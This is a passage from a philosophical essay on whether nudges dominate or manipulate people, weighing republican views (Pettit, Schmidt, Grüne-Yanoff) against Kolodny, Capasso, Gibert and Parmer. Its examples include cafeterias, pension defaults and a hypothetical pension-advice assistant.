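Because of the distinction, republicans need not require people to supervise every power that affects them, which nobody has time to do. Control can also be indirect. Drivers need not personally approve each change in traffic law, provided that others who act on their behalf can hold the lawmakers to account.

A relaxed person still has virtual control only if she can both find out what is happening and change it. A rider who has fallen asleep doesn't have it, because she won't notice if the horse strays. Neither does a rider whose reins have come loose, however closely she watches the road.

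By this standard, the woman with the pension assistant has a good deal of control over her contribution rate. She can pick one herself, check the assistant's choice and leave it alone, or not think about it until she has a reason to. But the maker also has power over her, because it decides what the assistant recommends and how it words the advice. Nothing in the app lets her control that power.

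She may well have agreed to it when she signed up, but Schmidt insists that consenting to a power is different from controlling it. Suppose you gave your partner the key to the cabinet with no right to ask for it back. You would have consented, perhaps sensibly, but from then on your partner would decide what you ate. Similarly, voters who elect a government that promised to use nudges don't control those nudges for the next five years just because they voted for it. They also need a way to object once they see what the nudges are like.

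### Grüne-Yanoff's charge

The philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff applied Pettit's account to nudging in 2012. As Schmidt quotes him, he argued that a government that adopts nudging policies increases its arbitrary power over its citizens and leaves them more exposed to interference. He concluded that "the mere mandate to enact these policies decreases liberty". On this view, a government could reduce its citizens' freedom by setting up a nudge unit, even before the unit had nudged anyone.

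The word "arbitrary" is essential to this argument. A government that gains a new power does not automatically dominate anyone with it, as the candy cabinet shows. Grüne-Yanoff therefore needs a reason to think that citizens could not control a power to nudge. The reason critics usually give is that nudges are hard to see. Schmidt reconstructs their argument in six steps, which run roughly as follows:

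1. Giving nudgers the power to nudge lets them influence other people's lives.
2. Such a power is a source of alien control unless the people subject to it suitably control it, directly or indirectly.
3. They can suitably control it only if the power and its use are suitably transparent.
4. By its very nature, the power to nudge cannot be suitably transparent, and nor can its use.
5. So nudgees do not suitably control the power to nudge.
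6. So the power to nudge is a source of alien control.

The conclusion follows from the steps, but Schmidt rejects the fourth. He accepts the first three, which any republican would find hard to deny.

Critics have offered two arguments for the fourth step. The first is that nudges work only when people don't know about them, so a nudger would have to choose between secrecy and failure. Schmidt cites early experiments in which nudges still worked after they were disclosed. He adds that it wouldn't matter if some people used the information to resist. A diner who wants chips, and sees that the restaurant serves salad with its burgers to improve his health, can order chips. Nobody who sincerely wants to respect diners' preferences should mind. And if openness did make nudges somewhat less effective, Schmidt thinks we should accept that loss to prevent some people from imposing their will on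 others.

### The watchful person

The second argument is that preventing domination takes more openness than nudgers could ever provide. Philosophers distinguish type transparency (openness about the kinds of nudge in use) from token transparency (openness about each instance).

Type transparency alone is not enough. Thaler and Sunstein imagine a government that announces it will use subliminal advertising to reduce violent crime and heavy drinking. Everyone would know about the policy, but nobody could tell when it was operating or what the messages said. Thaler and Sunstein object that such messages are invisible and so "impossible to monitor".

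Grüne-Yanoff concludes that people must know in each instance whether someone is nudging them. Schmidt replies that this asks too much. An absent-minded customer can miss a nudge that is in plain view, and her daydreaming doesn't give the cafeteria manager any extra power. A more reasonable requirement would be that people can easily recognize each nudge. But Schmidt is willing to grant that nudgers could not always meet even this requirement, and he does not think that control depends on it.

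Instead he adopts the philosopher Luc Bovens's test of whether a watchful person could detect the nudge. Such a person makes a reasonable effort to learn what kinds of nudge are in use and why, and can then work out when she has met one. For example, someone who has read that cafeterias rearrange food to promote healthy eating can look at the shelves and infer that the cafeteria is nudging her. Schmidt calls this "reasonable token inference transparency". It must continue after the nudge is in place, and it must include the nudger's purpose, because people cannot contest a policy if they don't know what it is for.

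To argue that most nudges can pass this test, Schmidt compares them with other public policies. Complex safety rules help determine how cars are built. Officials decide which medicines require a prescription, and European tariffs and subsidies affect which vegetables people can buy and at what price. Few shoppers could explain any of this, but a determined one could look it up. A switch from opting in to opting out is much easier to understand than the European Union's agricultural policy. Some nudges are hard to miss, such as the picture of a fly in many Dutch urinals, which is meant to improve men's aim.

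The comparison is a good reply to the claim that nudges are inherently hidden, since a critic who accepts ordinary regulation can't reject nudges just because most people fail to notice them. But it doesn't show that voters control nudges. If farm subsidies are so complicated that voters have little real control over them, nudges might be just as transparent as subsidies and just as far beyond voters' control.

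### Where seeing is not enough

Rejecting the fourth step blocks the transparency argument, but it does not prove that nudgees control the power to nudge. Schmidt himself says that transparency is necessary but not sufficient for control. A pension provider could publish every default it uses, with its reasons and test results, and still ignore every complaint. Its customers would then have no more control than the rider whose reins have come loose. Schmidt also argues that democratic institutions can supply the missing control over public nudges, but that is a separate claim and needs its own evidence.

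Schmidt's claim about transparency is also about what is feasible, so it does not excuse a government that could explain its nudges but chooses not to. It also does not excuse most businesses, which, he says, rarely publish their marketing strategies or their reasons for them.

He also makes an exception for framing and anchoring (influencing an estimate by mentioning a number first), which he concedes may work in more complicated ways and be harder to spot in single instances. He advises particular caution where incentives are poor and oversight is weak, and suggests American health care as an example. His reply is therefore weakest for the surgeon who chooses between survival and mortality figures. A watchful patient may know that wording matters in general, but she hears only one version and has to work out what the other would have been.

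Personalized nudges present a further problem because a watchful person recognizes a particular nudge by knowing its type, which is easiest when nudges of that type are alike. Anyone who knows the policy on cafeterias can check a cafeteria and compare notes with other customers. If the pension assistant words its advice differently for each customer, a customer who knows that it sometimes emphasizes losses still can't tell whether it did so for her, or why. The maker could solve this by recording each version and its purpose and letting her see the record, but someone would have to build that record, whereas customers can already see where a cafeteria puts the salad.

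Barton and Grüne-Yanoff (2015), in *From Libertarian Paternalism to Nudging—and Beyond*, explain that the two kinds of transparency also serve different purposes. A person needs to know about a particular instance of a nudge to avoid it, while the public needs to know about the type of nudge to contest the policy. They allow that democratic processes might make nudges legitimate, a much milder position than Grüne-Yanoff's earlier criticism of the mere mandate.

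Their distinction helps explain why Schmidt's standard can seem too lenient. A consumer group that studies cafeterias could keep their managers in check on behalf of thousands of diners who never notice how the shelves are arranged. That may give the diners enough indirect control over the managers' power to answer the domination objection. But it does not help an individual diner notice what is influencing her choice of lunch, so a critic who thinks hidden influence is manipulative can still object.

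### Are nudges too weak to dominate anyone?

Talk of masters and slaves may seem too strong for nudges in a cafeteria. Most nudges have modest effects, and even automatic enrolment adds little to what people save in the long run. It is hard to see an employer with so little influence as a tyrant.

Schmidt has two answers. First, a government that nudges systematically, in more and more areas of people's lives, may gain significant control over them even if no single nudge achieves much. Second, if we object to relations in which some people impose their will on others, then other things being equal we should avoid even minor ones where we can.

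The second answer proves little by itself, since other things are seldom equal and people may reasonably put up with a slight imposition for a better pension. Pettit also says that people may not need protection from interference whose penalties are relatively trivial. Republicans have good reason to set such a threshold, because critics accuse them of treating domination as so common that it is no longer worth complaining about.

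The first answer is better, but cumulative reach supports a charge of domination only when a single agent or an organized group has it. Suppose an employer nudges a woman about her pension, a supermarket about her food and a charity about her donations. Together they may influence much of her life, but each has only a little power, and nobody has the combined power unless they coordinate. A government department that influenced all three decisions would have that combined power, as would a company whose assistant advised her on all of them.

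The evidence of small effects also calls for caution, because studies of automatic enrolment measure what employers did with the form, whereas domination depends on what they could do with it. That includes things that would no longer count as nudging, such as hiding the opt-out. The small measured effect is probably a fair guide to the employer's power where the law forbids this and regulators enforce the ban, but it may understate that power where nothing forbids it.

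### Kolodny's challenge to republican freedom

So far both sides have assumed that an uncontrolled power is objectionable even if nobody misuses it. Kolodny (2023) disputes this in *The Pecking Order*. He argues that much of our political thinking, including our dislike of paternalism, rests on a concern for equality. We object to standing below other people. He thinks the republican account of freedom is a mistaken attempt to express that concern.

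His criticism, as Pettit reports it, has two parts. The first is that republicans worry about mere possibilities. If a man treats you well and always will, it seems odd to complain that "there is some counterfactual world in which he doesn't treat you well". The second is that republicans object to subjection to any will, including a group's. Together, these objections would mean that your neighbours dominate you, because they could conceivably band together and overpower you. If the bare possibility is enough, so does every other group strong enough to do the same, and no reform could ever free you.

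Pettit replies by distinguishing two kinds of possibility. It may be possible *for* an agent to interfere with you, as it is for the kind master, or it may merely be possible *that* such an agent will one day exist. The master's power is a fact about the actual world, even though he would use it only if he changed his mind. The neighbours have no such power, because they have not organized and none of them can count on the others. You might worry that they will organize, but only to the extent that you think it likely.

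Groups can dominate without a formal organization. Pettit gives the example of someone walking into a café full of hostile racists. If each of them knows that the others would back him up in taunting the newcomer or ordering him out, they already dominate him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts such cases with an ordinary class of students, who could drive their professor from the room if they all tried. It would be foolish for any student to start without some understanding that others will join in.

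This seems a good answer to the charge that domination is everywhere. It also suits nudging, where the agent usually already exists and has the means to act. The employer, for example, can change the form now. On Pettit's view, a firm that might one day buy the pension provider does not yet dominate anyone, because it cannot yet change the form.

Kolodny also argues against popular control as a remedy for domination. If citizens together can check the state, they seem to form a new and even greater power that nobody checks. Pettit answers that a people with a constitution is more like a team with a few agreed plans than a body that can decide to do anything it likes. Drivers jointly avoid collisions by following the rules of the road, but this gives them no joint plan for attacking cyclists. Similarly, voters can have a way to remove officials without having a way to persecute a particular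 citizen. How well this works in practice depends on the constitution, and Pettit offers it only as a sketch of how popular control could be possible.

He is less successful in explaining why power should trouble us when there is no prospect of its misuse. He says that someone's power over you is a concern both because they might use it and in itself, and that the second concern remains however unlikely they are to use it. Anyone who shares Kolodny's doubts will want to know why. An example from the political scientist Ian Shapiro strengthens those doubts. A playground bully could beat up any of the smaller children, but everyone knows that he attacks only the black children. It seems strange to say that he dominates the white children just as much.

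Pettit can grant that the black children are much worse off, since they have both grounds for concern. But the white children's safety still depends on the bully's prejudices, and it would end if those changed.

### Power or rank?

Kolodny's own complaint is about subordination, or being another person's inferior. On Pettit's account of his view, subordination differs from domination in ways that matter for nudging. A person can be subordinate because others have more influence or receive more respect than she does, even if they have no power to interfere with her. Only human beings can rank above her, so a company or a state cannot subordinate her, although the people who run it can. Subordination also requires that the stronger party exercise or welcome the power, or that the weaker party submit to it. And it is less objectionable, or not objectionable at all, when it is tempered, for instance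 by being brief, limited in scope or easy to escape.

Pettit concludes that the two ideals are different, each with its own attractions. He illustrates the difference with Torvald and Nora, the married couple in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Law and custom give Torvald power over his wife. He could in principle end her subordination himself by being entirely well disposed towards her and regretting his power. But his goodwill would not end his domination of her, which would require a change in the law or some other outside check.

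Schmidt, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, describes a case in which two people have power over each other but neither ranks above the other. Two perfectly matched gunslingers live in a lawless place, and either could kill the other by drawing first. Schmidt says that they dominate each other. Callum Zavos MacRae disagrees because he thinks that the complaint about domination was always about unequal status. Whether or not this counts as domination, each man has good reason to want the other's gun locked away, and inequality does not explain why.

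The dispute between Pettit and Kolodny remains unsettled. Sharp (2023), in *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?*, asks whether Kolodny adequately explains why hierarchies are objectionable in themselves. Kolodny's readers might ask Pettit much the same question about power. Icardi (2025), in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, thinks the two views are closer than Kolodny allows. She draws on Dorothea Gädeke, for whom domination depends on social norms and institutions that give some people a lower standing. Gädeke considers a man who has just escaped from slavery and robs an elderly slaveholder. For the moment he can do what he likes to his victim, but it would be odd to call him the dominator in a society that treats him as property. If domination requires such norms and institutions, chance encounters and imaginary alliances do not count as domination, and Icardi argues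 that this weakens some of Kolodny's objections.

### A nudger who never abuses the power

These views lead to different judgments of a nudger who always acts well. An example is an employer who chooses sensible defaults, explains them honestly and would never do otherwise, although no law, contract or staff council prevents her from doing so.

On Pettit's view, she may still dominate her employees. Their savings are their own affair, and she could mislead them about the plan tomorrow if she wished. Her good character makes this unlikely, but the employees still depend on it. She would have to accept some check that she could not remove at will to free them from that dependence.

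On Kolodny's view, as Pettit describes it, she can do much more to put things right herself. She can refuse to enjoy her position or to let anyone defer to her because of it. It also helps that employees can freely opt out of the default, since ease of escape is one of the things that temper an unequal relationship. But the job may be harder to leave than the default, so an easy opt-out tempers her power over one choice more than it tempers her position as their boss.

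Kolodny's account handles hidden nudges awkwardly. If subordination requires that the people involved be aware of it, then a nudge that no employee ever notices might subordinate nobody, while announcing it could make some of them feel inferior for the first time. Kolodny could answer that the employer subordinates them anyway if she welcomes her power over them. But if she neither welcomes it nor lets it show, he seems to have little to object to. Pettit can still object, because on his account people can be unfree without knowing it.

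The contrast is starker with the pension assistant because a company makes it. On Kolodny's view a company cannot be anyone's superior, so any complaint must be about the people who decide what the assistant does. He also holds that subordination arises only in genuine relationships between people, and the customer will probably never meet or think about these people. On Pettit's view the company still dominates her, because it knows it could mislead her about a basic part of her life and neither she nor anyone acting for her could stop it.

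Pettit's verdict need not involve blaming a nudger who has done nothing wrong. He thinks people can justifiably complain about domination even when there is no offender. Their complaint may then be against whoever could fix the problem, usually the state. The well-meaning employer did not write the employment law that leaves her unchecked. Her staff can admire how she runs the plan and still ask their representatives to change the law.

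## Views that merge the two wrongs

An employer who misleads her staff about their pension plan must have had the power to mislead them. If the staff had no means of stopping her, she also dominated them, and did so even before she misled them. Most manipulation involves domination in this way, because people rarely control those who manipulate them. This overlap can make the two wrongs that critics of nudging describe seem like a single wrong.

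### Manipulation as uncontrolled interference

Marianna Capasso, in *Manipulation as digital invasion*, develops this thought into a theory. She writes about digital nudges, which steer people through the design of websites and apps, and starts from Pettit's republicanism. Pettit holds that interference takes away a person's freedom only when that person does not control it, and he calls uncontrolled interference "invasion". He counts manipulation as a form of interference, so Capasso applies the same condition to it.

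Capasso separates what manipulation is from what makes it objectionable. As an activity, manipulation misrepresents someone's options without stating falsehoods, and leaves her unsure how the influence works and what it is for. A manipulator need not bypass her reasoning. He can use correct arguments, overwhelm her with information, or narrow her options without explaining why. Whether he also invades her choice depends on whether she has what Capasso calls a net of protection. This includes courts, watchdogs, ombudsmen and critical media, which together penalize such conduct, or at least make it easy to detect and contest.

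The theory explains why a benevolent manipulator is still a problem, since he keeps the power to manipulate. It also explains why disclosure may not be enough, because people can know exactly what a platform is doing to them and still be unable to change it, and why a partner who serves dinner on smaller plates at your request does not make you less free. Capasso also has less need than other critics to settle which definition of manipulation is right, because she can ask who controls the influence on any of them.

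But suppose the maker of the pension assistant words one customer's advice so that she misjudges what a lower rate would cost her, and gives another customer honest advice. The maker has the same uncontrolled power over both. If their lack of control were the whole complaint, both customers would have the same complaint, yet the misled customer seems to have an extra one. Capasso can reply that the maker has interfered with one customer and merely could interfere with the other. That is true, but this difference lies in what the maker did, since both customers equally lack control.

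A republican might insist that the misleading advice is objectionable only because the customer could not control it. To test this claim, we need to know what Capasso would say about a nudge that its target controls.

### Interests and valued options

Capasso gives four conditions for wrongful digital nudges. A nudge that meets at least one of them is an invasion, and so dominates the person it steers:

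1. The nudge does not track the person's interests or conform to them.
2. It turns options that matter to her into distorted ones.
3. It exposes her to uncontrolled misrepresentation.
4. It leaves her no way to check the interference and counter it.

The last two conditions are about control. Capasso's examples of uncontrolled misrepresentation include an experiment in which researchers altered many Facebook users' news feeds without telling them. The conditions about interests and valued options do not mention control. She illustrates them with nudges that promote fraud or discrimination against users and nudges that make things worse for people with eating disorders.

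Because one condition is enough for domination, a nudge could dominate a person who controls it. Suppose the pension assistant's customers elect a board that can withdraw any of its messages. One message persuades a customer to choose a rate she can't afford, and the board withdraws it as soon as she complains. The message did not serve her interests, so it meets the condition. But it came from a power she controls through the board, and on Capasso's central claim such a power does not dominate her.

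One possible solution is to read the condition about interests as a condition about control. In his 1997 book *Republicanism*, Pettit called interference arbitrary unless something forced it to track the interests and ideas of the person affected. A master who treats his slave well still fails this test, because nothing forces him to do so. If Capasso means the same, her condition is about checks on the nudger and adds little to the two that already concern control. But her wording is about whether a nudge actually tracks someone's interests. Read that way, the condition adds a wrong that does not depend on control, though it looks more like harm than manipulation. For example, an adviser who sincerely recommends the wrong pension fails to serve his client's interests without manipulating him.

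The condition about valued options comes closer to the manipulation objection. An option is distorted when a person misunderstands it, and she can misunderstand it whether or not she could have the nudge withdrawn. Capasso reports that Pettit does not regard opt-out organ donation as manipulative, because the default does not distort people's options. That reason would be equally strong or weak whoever ran the donor register. Capasso limits the condition to choices that matter in social life, starting with the liberties the law already protects and allowing additions as technology changes. This limit excludes trivial distortions, but it doesn't make distortion depend on who controls the nudge.

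The best way to repair the theory is to require lack of control in every case of domination. Capasso comes close to this elsewhere in the chapter, where she writes that digital manipulation dominates people when it affects socially significant choices and is neither suitably justified and transparent nor under democratic control. Interests and valued options would then determine how much an uncontrolled nudge matters. The theory would be consistent, but it would no longer give any reason to object to a controlled nudge that distorts an important choice.

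Capasso calls manipulation "prima facie wrongful" because it fails to respect the integrity of our cognitive capacities, so she doesn't quite say that such a nudge would be innocent. She adds that this shows only that manipulation needs a justification, but most people who make the manipulation objection would ask for little more. Her theory works best as an account of when manipulation makes people unfree, and people may also object to it on other grounds.

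### Boiling down to several worries

Schmidt and Engelen suspect that the charge of manipulation has no content of its own, though they do not claim that manipulation is a kind of domination. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, for example, calls nudges an affront to human dignity, and Schmidt and Engelen ask which feature of a nudge could justify such strong language. One candidate is that nudges work covertly, though a hypnotist who announces his intentions at the start of his act can still manipulate his subjects. Another is that nudges bypass people's rational capacities or exploit their weaknesses. If manipulation is some mixture of these features, then answering the worries about transparency and rationality also answers the charge of manipulation. Schmidt and Engelen therefore conclude that the manipulation objection "seems to boil down to" objections they have already discussed.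 They advise defenders of nudging to address those instead, including the worry about dominating control.

This is good advice because it replaces a vague accusation with questions researchers can investigate. Schmidt and Engelen point out that some nudges work by making people think. Seat-belt alarms and traffic-light labels on food, for example, draw people's attention to something they have reason to care about. Researchers could test whether a pension default ever has that effect, but they would need a definition of manipulation before they could test whether the default is manipulative.

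But showing that a complaint has several parts doesn't show that the parts are the same. If a guest complains that a hotel is dirty and noisy, cleaning the rooms won't make them quieter. Schmidt and Engelen themselves divide autonomy into four dimensions: freedom of choice, having desires that are truly one's own, rational agency, and the absence of domination. They describe the last as less about psychology than about the power relationships people are in. So even if "manipulation" is only a loose name for damage to rational agency, that damage is still distinct from domination.

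They mention in passing an example that illustrates the difference. The British government partly privatized its nudge unit, and some critics feared that this had left a gap in democratic accountability. If the unit had drafted a tax reminder before the sale and the tax office sent out the same text afterwards, the reminder would affect readers' reasoning in the same way, but citizens might have less control over the people who wrote the next one. Rewriting the reminder to include an explanation of the nudge would help readers reason but would not give anyone more say over the unit.

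Worries about manipulation and domination are easy to confuse when the topic is transparency, because secrecy makes nudges harder both to resist and to contest. A critic who complains that nudges are hidden may have either worry in mind.

A charge of manipulation normally implies that somebody has done wrong, and the reduction leaves this out. One of Cohen's examples of small, everyday manipulations is toothpaste. Manufacturers add titanium dioxide, which cleans nothing, because people subconsciously expect white paste to whiten their teeth. This influence bypasses reason and few customers know about it, but hardly anyone would feel wronged to learn of it. So interfering with people's reasoning may not be what makes manipulation wrong.

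### Wrong only when it infringes another right

Gibert (2023), in *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation*, defends the Reductive View, on which manipulation is wrong if, only if and because it influences the target's practical reasoning, other than by giving her additional reasons, in a way that infringes one of her other rights against interference. She rejects what she calls the Reasoning View, on which wrongful manipulation is wrong because it impairs or bypasses the target's practical reasoning, or influences it non-rationally.

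Gibert's argument relies on examples in which one person makes someone else reason less well and seems to do nothing wrong. Parmer (2024) collects several in *Manipulation in Work and Play*, an unpublished reply to Gibert. A lawyer chooses a charismatic family man as an expert witness, hoping to win over the jury. A negotiator plays on her opponent's ego. A basketball player taunts an opponent for playing safe until he starts taking foolish risks, and a chess player picks her teeth to distract her opponent. Gibert stipulates that nobody suffers substantial harm or loses anything else they have a right to. She reports the intuition that these manipulators don't wrong their targets even slightly.

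She contrasts the flattering negotiator with one who brings up sensitive information about the man across the table to make him too ashamed to bargain well. The second negotiator does seem to wrong him. But both make him reason worse, so it is hard to explain on the Reasoning View why only the second wrongs him. Gibert can say that only the second infringes some other right of his, presumably a right to privacy.

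Another of her examples closely resembles a nudge. A saleswoman shows a customer the suits first and then the sweaters and ties. The price of a suit makes a tie seem cheap, and he spends more than he would have had he seen them in reverse order. If the saleswoman does him no wrong, it is hard to see how a cafeteria director wrongs anyone by putting the apples first.

A critic of automatic enrolment would have to say which right it infringes. If the employer's letter exaggerates the plan's benefits, employees can appeal to a right not to be misled. If the letter is accurate, an employee might still object that nobody should take part of her pay without asking her. That complaint may be reasonable, but it is about her pay, not her reasoning. Gibert would regard this as progress, because we can discuss whether employees have such a right without first agreeing on a definition of manipulation.

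In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, Cohen reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. He argues that manipulation is not even pro tanto wrong, because no wrong-making feature is present in every case of it. Some manipulators deceive people, exploit them or disrespect their autonomy, but others do none of these things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his example of using non-rational influence to calm a person's insecurities so that a conversation goes more smoothly. Cohen's argument supports Gibert's claim that manipulation is not wrong as such, but it does not establish her further claim that wrongful manipulation always infringes some other right. Some kinds might be wrong because of what they do to people's reasoning, even if other kinds are harmless.

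### How good are the counterexamples?

Parmer defends the view that manipulation is "wrong by default", meaning that it is wrong unless it has a special justification. He makes two replies to Gibert's cases.

First, people dispute whether such tactics are acceptable. Some writers on negotiation think the parties should look for an agreement that suits them both and should not mislead or bluff. One of them discusses doing someone a small favour so that he will feel indebted when the serious bargaining begins. American judges can exclude relevant evidence that might mislead a jury. Referees in American football penalize unsportsmanlike conduct, and rugby players risk a penalty for faking an injury. The chess player's opponent could fairly call her a bad sport.

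These disputes only slightly weaken Gibert's appeal to intuition. Parmer acknowledges that writers on professional ethics usually focus on deception, but Gibert's negotiator and basketball player deceive nobody. A rule against misleading evidence also does not obviously prevent a lawyer from preferring a likeable expert.

Parmer's second reply is better. Even if all these tactics are permissible, that may be because the people involved are competing. Knocking someone out is wrong by default, and a boxer may do it only because both fighters have entered the ring. Similarly, negotiators and basketball players may give up their claim not to be manipulated by each other for the benefits of such contests. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a related view, on which the usual presumption against manipulation does not apply at all to trickery in games or to a play that works on its audience's emotions.

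Gibert anticipates this reply and finds it mysterious why, if negotiators give up their claim not to be manipulated, it is still wrong to shame one of them with his past. Parmer answers that people give up particular claims all the time. A guest you invite into your house is not trespassing, but you can still complain if he breaks down a door. Similarly, a negotiator who has given up his claim against manipulation still has his claim to privacy. Parmer concedes that someone would have to study each activity to explain why its participants give up one claim and not another.

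Gibert also gives an example outside competition, in which a police negotiator exploits a hostage taker's fragile masculinity to make him surrender and owes him no apology afterwards. Parmer points out that the police also owe him no apology for locking him up, but that this doesn't show that locking people up is innocent by default.

Parmer's other criticism is of the Reductive View itself. In one example, Molly and Sue both like Tom, who is not tall. Molly truthfully tells him that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested. Gibert agrees that Molly wrongs Tom and explains this by his right not to be misled. But she has no general theory of rights against interference, so Parmer objects that she has brought in this one to deal with an awkward case. He also doubts that any such theory could forbid misleading people while allowing manipulation,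 given how similar the two are. Many people who complain of manipulation also seem to think it is wrong in itself, so Gibert needs to explain why they are mistaken.

None of this refutes Gibert, who could develop the missing theory. For nudging, though, Parmer's point about competition matters more than who wins the overall argument. An employee filling in a pension form expects help from her employer, as a patient does from her surgeon, and neither has entered a contest. So even if trash talk is innocent, we can infer little from that about whether an employer may take advantage of his staff's inertia. The saleswoman is the hardest case to place, because shoppers know that she wants to sell them things but may not see themselves as competing with her.

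### An act and a standing relation

Gibert's Reductive View is hard to combine with Pettit's view, although her talk of rights against interference may sound republican. The Reductive View applies only when somebody actually affects the target's reasoning in a way that infringes a right. On Pettit's view, an uncontrolled power to interfere is enough for domination. The maker of the pension assistant has never misled its customer, so it has not infringed her rights in this way, but on Pettit's view it still dominates her.

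The two wrongs also begin and end at different times. If the maker sends the customer a misleading message in March, it infringes her right then, and it might make amends by apologizing and paying her back. But it has dominated her since it first gained unchecked power to mislead her, and an apology does not end that domination.

Adding a right not to live under another's uncontrolled power would not close the gap in Gibert's account, because the maker would infringe that right simply by having the power, before it sent any messages. The infringement would be the same whether the messages were honest or misleading, so the right could not explain what is wrong with the misleading ones. Gibert therefore merges manipulation with other wrongful acts, such as misleading people or invading their privacy, and leaves domination separate. If she is right, critics of nudging should describe the wrong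 in the influence differently, but they should still ask separately whether the influence is wrong and whether the power behind it is wrong.

### When the target has control

Capasso's view is therefore the only one on which domination might be what makes manipulation wrong. Whether domination does so depends on whether anything is wrong with manipulation when the target fully controls the manipulator's power. If nothing is, critics of nudging could ask only who controls the nudges and ignore how they influence people.

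Some everyday cases suggest that control makes manipulation harmless. In Cohen's example of an ordinary morning, a woman has set her alarm clock ten minutes fast so that a false sense of urgency will get her out of bed. She tricks herself every day and has no complaint, since she can correct the clock whenever she likes. But she also chose the trick, so her consent may explain why it is harmless just as well as her control does.

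The usual explanations of why manipulation is wrong count against merging it with domination. Sunstein gives Kantian and welfarist grounds, and neither refers to who controls the manipulator's power. If a lie insults the person who hears it, it does so even if she can dismiss the liar afterwards. Renzo's explanation, that even a well-meaning manipulator imposes an end on the person he influences, is harder to classify. A republican could answer that a manipulator imposes nothing on a person who controls his power. But she may be able to stop or redirect that power without knowing how he is using it now.

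Defenders of the merger could reply that such a person does not fully control the power, because full control means approving each use of it. Manipulation under full control would then be almost impossible, and manipulation and domination would nearly always occur together. But by this standard, the partner with the smaller plates would dominate you every night you failed to notice them, even though you could end the arrangement whenever you wanted. Republicans normally require only that you can set the terms and enforce them, and by that standard your partner does not dominate you but could still trick you on a particular evening.

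## Manipulating without dominating

If manipulation can occur without domination, one person should be able to manipulate another without having uncontrolled power over her. Offices are a good place to look for examples, because people often manipulate their bosses.

Suppose Daniel, a junior analyst, wants his manager, Helen, to send him to a conference in Lisbon. He thought her last presentation was muddled, but he tells her it was the clearest explanation of the budget he has ever heard, waits for her to look pleased, and then asks about Lisbon. She agrees, although one of his colleagues had a better claim to the place.

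Daniel's praise counts as manipulation on most accounts. He tries to give Helen a belief he thinks is false, hides what the praise is for, and picks praise because it works on her. *Psychological interference, liberty and technology* (Sætra and Mills, 2022) quotes the bioethicists Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp, who list "flattery and other appeals to emotional weaknesses" among manipulative strategies.

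Yet Daniel hardly dominates Helen. She decides what he works on and whether he keeps his job. She can ask someone else about the presentation, or cancel the trip next week. If she finds out what he did, he will suffer for it. Gädeke (2020), in *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, notes that Pettit repeatedly describes a dominating power as one that its holder can use "at little cost", and Daniel's flattery could have serious consequences for him.

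Daniel, if anyone, depends on another person's goodwill, which may be why he flatters Helen instead of simply asking. The wives in Costa's example, who charm their husbands to avoid interference, are in a similar position. If nothing checks Helen's power over her staff, she dominates Daniel while he manipulates her.

### Is every success a brief domination?

A republican can reply that Helen's power over Daniel's career is irrelevant. While he is flattering her, she doesn't know it, so she can't stop him or control how he steers her decision. Sætra and Mills themselves describe manipulation as perverting the way a person decides in order to subject her will to the manipulator's, which sounds a lot like domination. Schmidt adds that, for republicans, using an uncontrolled power reduces freedom more than merely having it. On this view, every successful piece of covert influence, including Daniel's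 flattery, is a short spell of domination.

Pettit's view of muggers supports this reply. He thinks a mugger who points a gun at you in a park dominates you, even if the two of you never meet again. So domination can apparently last only a minute or two.

Gädeke argues that republicans face a dilemma about whom a mugger dominates. If he dominates everyone he could shoot, then he dominates even a sunbather who hasn't seen him, and the concept of domination is far too broad. If he dominates only the person he threatens, then domination lasts only as long as the threat and is no different from interference. She responds by tying domination to social norms, which make a power robust enough to survive changes in the circumstances. An ordinary mugger's power is only opportunistic, and he loses it when someone turns up who can stop him.

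Daniel's power is opportunistic too. It depends on Helen's mood and on nobody telling her what he said about the presentation at lunch. Gädeke remarks that a slave may well be cleverer than his master, but the master still has the legal power of an owner. A slave who outwits his master on some occasion does not become the master.

Her solution would rule out brief dominations, but many republicans will find it unacceptable because it implies that ordinary muggers dominate nobody. In *Replies*, Kolodny also suggests that if his criticisms of republicanism don't apply to her theory, that is because it isn't a theory of domination.

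Republicans can answer the reply without accepting Gädeke's theory by distinguishing control over an act from control over a standing power. Domination concerns the standing power. Helen has no control over Daniel's flattery as he delivers it, but she has plenty of control over his power to influence her, since she can stop consulting him, check what he tells her or move him to another team.

The candy cabinet example shows that republicans already think this way. If the owner asks for her key tonight, her partner can refuse until tomorrow, and she can do nothing about it in the meantime. Schmidt still says that the owner controls her partner's power.

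The mugger's victim has no such control, because she can't dismiss him or set terms for how he uses the gun. One can therefore agree with Pettit about muggers and still deny that Daniel dominates Helen.

We then need another explanation of how Daniel wrongs her, and Sætra and Mills offer one that does not mention domination. They hold that people are free when they act on their own will and it has formed without interference for which others are morally responsible. By that standard, Daniel made Helen less free on one occasion, whoever has power in the office. Republicans would not call her unfree if she controls the power he used, but they can agree that he treated her badly.

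### Smaller plates, by request

The woman who asks her partner to serve dinner on smaller plates also controls the power that affects her, so nobody dominates her, even on evenings when she eats less without noticing the plates. It is harder to say whether her partner manipulates her, because she asked for the smaller plates.

Consent can change what kind of act someone performs, or it can only make the act permissible. Taking a woman's coat is not theft if she gives it to you, because theft requires that the owner has not agreed. A surgeon still cuts a patient who has agreed to an operation, but the consent makes the cutting permissible. If manipulation is like theft, the woman's request means that her partner does not manipulate her. If it is like surgery, her partner does manipulate her, but her request makes this permissible.

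Accounts of manipulation disagree about whether her consent removes the manipulation. On the hidden-influence account it probably does, because she knows about the arrangement and could easily spot the plates. On the bypassing account her consent only excuses the manipulation, because on evenings when she doesn't notice the plates, they affect her just as they would if she had never agreed. On the trickery account, the answer depends on how the plates work. If they make a portion look larger than it is, her partner is trying to give her a false impression, even though she asked for it.

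Schmidt and Engelen describe a hypnotist who manipulates people after telling them that he will. The example suggests that consent may excuse manipulation, but that the act is still manipulation. So does an example in Klenk's *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2024), of people who willingly adopt a health assistant that uses manipulative tactics because they are effective. Klenk leaves open whether such arrangements are legitimate, but he still calls the tactics manipulative.

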